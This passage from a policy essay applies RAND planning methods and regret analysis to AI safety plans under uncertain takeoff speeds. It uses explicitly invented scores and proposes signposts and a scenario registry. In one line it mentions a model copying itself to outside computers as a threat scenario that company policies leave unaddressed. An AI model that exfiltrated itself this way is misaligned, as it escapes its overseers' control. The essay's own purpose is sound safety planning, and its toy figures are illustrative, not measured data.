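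There is little hard evidence that the method works, and Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's value. In one of Dewar's examples, from late 2000, a manufacturer seemed to have assumed that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. The company was less surprised than it would otherwise have been, but still not fully prepared.

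### Robust Decision Making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out another RAND method, Robust Decision Making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). A robust plan, as Lempert and Popper use the term, does acceptably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens, even if it is not the best plan for any particular future. Analysts run each plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and run it again.

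The response and duration tests can serve as a very small model of this kind, with invented numbers. Suppose that at today's pace of progress, the danger arrives 6, 12 or 24 months after an AI model crosses the threshold. Progress may be a quarter, one, two or four times as fast as today, and the developer may take 1, 3 or 6 months to notice the crossing. This gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 futures. The first plan below needs six months to build its safeguard and keeps it for 29 months, which is how long Anthropic's promise to pause lasted.

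| Plan | Futures in which it works | Safeguard comes too late | Safeguard ends too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the safeguard after noticing, keep it 29 months | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Build it in advance, keep it 29 months | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| Build it in advance, keep it eight years | 32 | 4 | 0 |

In all four futures where the third plan fails, progress is at least twice as fast as today and detection takes at least three months. If the developer always noticed within a month, the plan would work in all 36 futures. Finding such patterns is the most useful part of the method because planners can then see what to fix next.

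A plan that works in 32 of 36 futures doesn't therefore have an 89% chance of success, because the analyst chose the futures and could lower the figure by adding more fast ones. The method also can't reveal failures that its model leaves out, such as a developer noticing the danger and carrying on anyway.

### Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways

The third method is to plan for changes of course. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) give each measure a "sell-by date", the time at which it will no longer meet its goals, which differs between futures. The planner works out which measures could replace it and draws the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations for changing lines. People change measures when a trigger is reached, such as a certain sea level. For a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the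 current policy would probably work for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten years.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences, approved in 2012, is a well-developed example of this kind of planning. It assumes that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100 but can adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 m, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that it monitors changes in the estuary, such as the rate of sea level rise and the condition of the defences, every five years and updates the plan every ten.

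In *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency moved the deadline for deciding the future of the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option must be working by 2070. Upgrades upstream of the barrier must now be finished by 2050 instead of 2065. The agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream upgrades, up from five. A similar underestimate of preparation time would make the tripwire plan, used earlier to explain the response test, fail. If preparation took 12 months instead of six, the plan would miss its 12-month deadline even at today's pace.

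The Thames plan has lasted well so far. The Environment Agency added the 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page in August 2026, so regular reviews have continued through several changes of prime minister.

But sea level is much easier to plan around than AI. Anyone can measure it, and no company has a commercial reason to hide it. Haasnoot and colleagues think a sell-by date only has to be roughly right, for example, 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. The latest date there is 1.5 times as far away as the earliest, whereas the slow takeoff is 40 times as long as the fast one. The Environment Agency checks every five years, which gives it 11 chances to change course between 2012 and 2070. An AI company would need to check about every eight days to get as many chances in a three-month takeoff.

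A company could set its AI safety plan to expire when the measured pace of progress reaches a certain level, rather than on a calendar date. The tripwire plan stops working once progress is a third faster than when the company wrote it. If a replacement takes a year to prepare, the company has to start work on it a year before progress reaches that pace. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic is already past that threshold, so a company in its position with a plan from mid-2025 should have started on a replacement long ago.

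A map of pathways would also show which choices close off others. For example, a government that makes society more resilient can still agree to a slowdown later, but if developers release the weights of a dangerous model, no government can then switch to a plan that depends on containing that model.

### What AI policy has borrowed

Researchers have recommended these methods for AI more often than they have used them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know and revise their controls as they learn. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal for software that would test AI policies against tens of thousands of futures, reports no known use of such testing in AI governance. It also warns that if many think tanks used the same model, they would all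 make the same mistakes.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Mengesha argues that company policies have clear triggers for their own models but include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. For example, the policies have no explicit response to a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself.

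Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a registry of such scenarios. Each company or agency would file a plan for each scenario, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. Filing the plans in advance would save time in a fast takeoff, and the authority could look for plans that depend on one another. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments both depend partly on what competitors do, so the authority might find that each was waiting for the other.

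Mengesha's proposal is based partly on experiments on climate cooperation, in which players must jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know the threshold for catastrophe, they invest too little, even if they understand the danger and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers don't know what level of AI is dangerous either. They could learn from the registry how others intend to respond, but not where the danger lies. Someone would also have to decide whether a trigger had been met before taking a company's bond, and Anthropic's repeated changes to its automated-research threshold suggest that this could be hard.

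### The eight cases side by side

The table applies the first three steps of Assumption-Based Planning to the eight cases.

| Plan | Load-bearing assumption about speed | Fast case | Slow case | Signpost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The company notices a threshold and acts before danger arrives | Only finished safeguards help; the next report may be too late | Regular reports help, but voluntary promises may lapse | The company discovers an acceleration only after it happens |
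| OpenAI's shared limits | Developers agree before they reach a limit, then wait long enough | A limit arrives before an agreement, or the wait is very long | Little waiting, but many more developers can reach the limit | Models approach the first proposed limit with no agreement |
| Google DeepMind's plan | People have time to learn from each generation of AI | Human judgment falls behind | More time to learn, but today's methods may go out of use | A new model arrives before staff finish studying the last |
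| Using a lead for safety research | The lead outlasts the research | Rivals may catch up within weeks | The leader may fall behind before the handoff | A rival closes the gap faster than expected |
| US–China slowdown | Monitoring is ready before takeoff ends, and the deal lasts | Only a crude halt is possible | Less delay to gain, and a risk of sudden takeoff if the deal collapses | Takeoff is closer than the time needed to build the equipment |
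| Treaty halt or threat of sabotage | The treaty starts before takeoff, or rivals see danger in time to attack | Both probably come too late | The treaty must last decades; rivals may never see a clear reason to attack | Dangerous models spread, or spies can't judge a project's progress |
| Laws and release controls | Officials hear of danger in time to act | Routine reports arrive near the end; emergency orders can work | Time to improve the rules, but compute thresholds go out of date | Companies use powerful new models for months before reporting on them |
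| Resilience | Society can learn from each shock before the next | Only existing defences help | Defences improve, but people may gradually lose influence | Problems arrive faster than people fix them |

Some of these signposts have already appeared. Anthropic has admitted that it identified a significant acceleration only after it happened, and the number of unpatched flaws it had reported tripled between May and November 2026. Under Assumption-Based Planning, either would be a reason to review the plan without waiting for agreement about takeoff speed, even though neither proves that a fast takeoff has begun.

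### A worked example of regret

The methods above can narrow the choice of plans. One way to pick from those that remain is to compare regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. The minimax regret rule is to pick the plan whose largest regret in any future is smallest.

The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Regret is in parentheses.

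| Plan | Fast | Middle | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | 20 (40) | 55 (20) | 70 (15) | 40 |
| Slowdown agreed in advance | 60 (0) | 75 (0) | 50 (35) | 35 |
| Resilience alone | 10 (50) | 45 (30) | 85 (0) | 50 |
| Prepared slowdown, used only on a signpost | 45 (15) | 70 (5) | 80 (5) | 15 |

The prepared slowdown ranks first under this rule. It isn't the best plan for any of the three speeds, but it is never much worse than the best one. Governments would build the monitoring equipment and write the agreement in advance, then slow development only if a signpost showed that takeoff was fast enough to require it.

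That advantage depends on the signpost. If the signpost fails in the fast case, governments don't slow down in time and the prepared slowdown's score falls from 45 to 20. Its largest regret becomes 40, so the slowdown agreed in advance is the best plan, with a largest regret of 35. A late warning could still be enough. If it gave a score of 32.5, halfway between success and failure, the prepared slowdown's largest regret would be 27.5 and it would still be the best plan.

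Early detection therefore adds up to 25 points to the prepared slowdown's score in the fast case. It adds nothing to a slowdown already in force, and it would do little for governments that had prepared nothing. If a false alarm triggered an unnecessary slowdown in the slow case and nobody reversed it, the prepared slowdown's score could fall from 80 to 50. Its largest regret would then be 35, the same as that of the slowdown agreed in advance.

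The scores are debatable. RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as AI's risks become more severe and spread more easily, which might justify giving it more than 10 points in the fast case. But even if it scored 60 points in that case, resilience alone would have a regret of 30 in the middle case, twice the prepared slowdown's largest regret.

A more basic objection is that minimax regret ignores probabilities. Suppose someone gives the fast case a 50% chance, the middle case 40% and the slow case 10%. The slowdown agreed in advance then averages 65, compared with 58.5 for the prepared slowdown, even if the signpost works perfectly. If they instead give 10%, 50% and 40%, the prepared slowdown is better by 69 to 63.5, even if the signpost always fails in the fast case. People who have reasonable probabilities should use them. Minimax regret is more useful when people disagree so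 much about the probabilities that no average would satisfy them.

Adding a plan nobody would choose can also change which plan the rule selects. Suppose the signpost fails in the fast case, so the rule selects the slowdown agreed in advance. Adding a plan that scores 95 in the slow case and zero in the others raises the largest regret of the slowdown agreed in advance from 35 to 45. The prepared slowdown's largest regret stays at 40, which is now tied with company thresholds for the smallest. The rule no longer selects the slowdown agreed in advance, although none of the original scores has changed. Anyone using minimax regret therefore needs to say which plans they compared and why.

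### Signposts for takeoff speed

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. They describe how the oil company Shell, while considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform, worried that a friendlier Soviet Union might sell cheap gas to Europe. Its planners identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan as people who might lead such a change. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, a public appointment that would be hard to fake. If an AI company stopped hiring human researchers while its research sped up, that might be a similar sign, although the company could also be trying to save money.

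| Possible signpost | What would suggest a fast takeoff | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time between doublings of software efficiency | Each doubling takes less time than the last | One new method can look like a trend |
| Share of research that AI leads | The share and the pace of progress rise together | Companies grade themselves; the share can rise without faster progress |
| Gap between internal and public models | The gap widens quickly | A company may simply have delayed a release |
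| Chip purchases and electricity use | Both rise sharply | Better software on existing chips could drive takeoff without either |
| Unemployment or a major AI incident | Either appears suddenly | Either could come after takeoff is over |

The first of these is the most direct, but it takes time. In the toy model of the feedback loop with r = 2, someone who waits for the second doubling to finish has the answer after 18 months, six months before the model's theoretical limit. If the same pattern fitted into a three-month takeoff, the answer would come with about three weeks left. Measurement error makes this worse. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied so much with the method that two measurements could easily suggest a false acceleration or miss a real one.

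Crises are easier to notice. Predd and colleagues describe each crisis in RAND's games as a signpost on the way to transformative AI. But a government that waits for a crisis may have little time left to respond. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* makes a related point about secrecy. If everyone hides what they know for as long as possible, a signpost may appear only when people already need to act. Preparing for many futures is then safer than waiting for a signpost, but also more expensive.

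Using several signposts helps, but someone has to decide how many must agree. Suppose there are three, each with a 70% chance of detecting a fast takeoff and a 20% chance of raising a false alarm otherwise. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that the probability of a fast takeoff is 20%.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Fast takeoffs detected | False alarms when takeoff isn't fast | Chance that an alarm is right |
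|---|---|---|---|
| Any one signpost | 97% | 49% | 33% |
| At least two | 78% | 10% | 65% |
| All three | 34% | 1% | 91% |

Governments could combine these rules, so that one signpost triggers something cheap and easy to reverse, such as sending in more inspectors, and two trigger the slowdown. But if all three signposts use the same company's data, they may fail together. Mengesha adds that false alarms create pressure to relax standards, and that without steady funding, continuous monitoring turns into occasional check-ins. Governments would be most likely to cut that funding in a slow takeoff, after years of quiet.

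### Dividing effort between fast and slow futures

In an essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, although a slow one would be more desirable. In a slow takeoff, researchers would understand the danger better and far more people would work on it, perhaps increasing the amount of safety work hundreds of times over. A little extra work today would therefore matter more in a fast takeoff.

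Suppose that each tenfold increase in total safety work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If a slow takeoff would bring 100 times as much work as a fast one, an extra year of one researcher's time does 100 times as much good in the fast case. If a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and a slow one 80%, a year of research that helps only in the fast case is worth 25 times as much as a year that helps only in the slow case (0.2 × 100 ÷ 0.8).

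This could be wrong if a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless, because a little more work might then make no difference. A reader of the essay raised this possibility, and the reply was that it justified only a modest adjustment, since nobody has strong evidence about how hard the problem is. The essay also doesn't consider that AI could do a lot of the safety research, even in a fast takeoff. If a slow takeoff brought only four times as much work as a fast one, the two kinds of research in the example would be equally valuable.

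Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead argue that anyone who can influence takeoff speed should generally try to slow it, so they shouldn't plan as if a fast takeoff were certain. Slowing takeoff can conflict with making a fast takeoff safer. For example, AI modelled closely on the brain might be harder to understand, and so more dangerous in a fast takeoff, but it might also be less able to improve itself quickly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think people should perhaps prefer it for that reason.

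Dewar and colleagues' two questions about warning time are also a reason to start with the fast case, because a slow takeoff usually leaves time to prepare later. The exception is work that takes many years. An eight-year research programme has to begin within the first two years of a ten-year takeoff to finish in time, possibly before anyone is sure that takeoff is slow.

Trying to prepare for every takeoff speed can leave a company with no working safeguard. Suppose it has 100 engineers and wants two safeguards, one for a fast takeoff and one for a slow takeoff. Each needs 60 engineers for a year and is useless until finished. If the company splits its engineers equally, it will have neither safeguard at the end of the year. It would do better to finish the one for a fast takeoff first and have the other 40 engineers start on the second. An equal split makes more sense for work that is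 useful from the beginning and brings smaller gains as more people join, such as searching for software flaws. Better measurement of AI progress involves less of a trade-off, because the same team can detect an acceleration if takeoff is fast and help a government avoid slowing development unnecessarily if it is slow.
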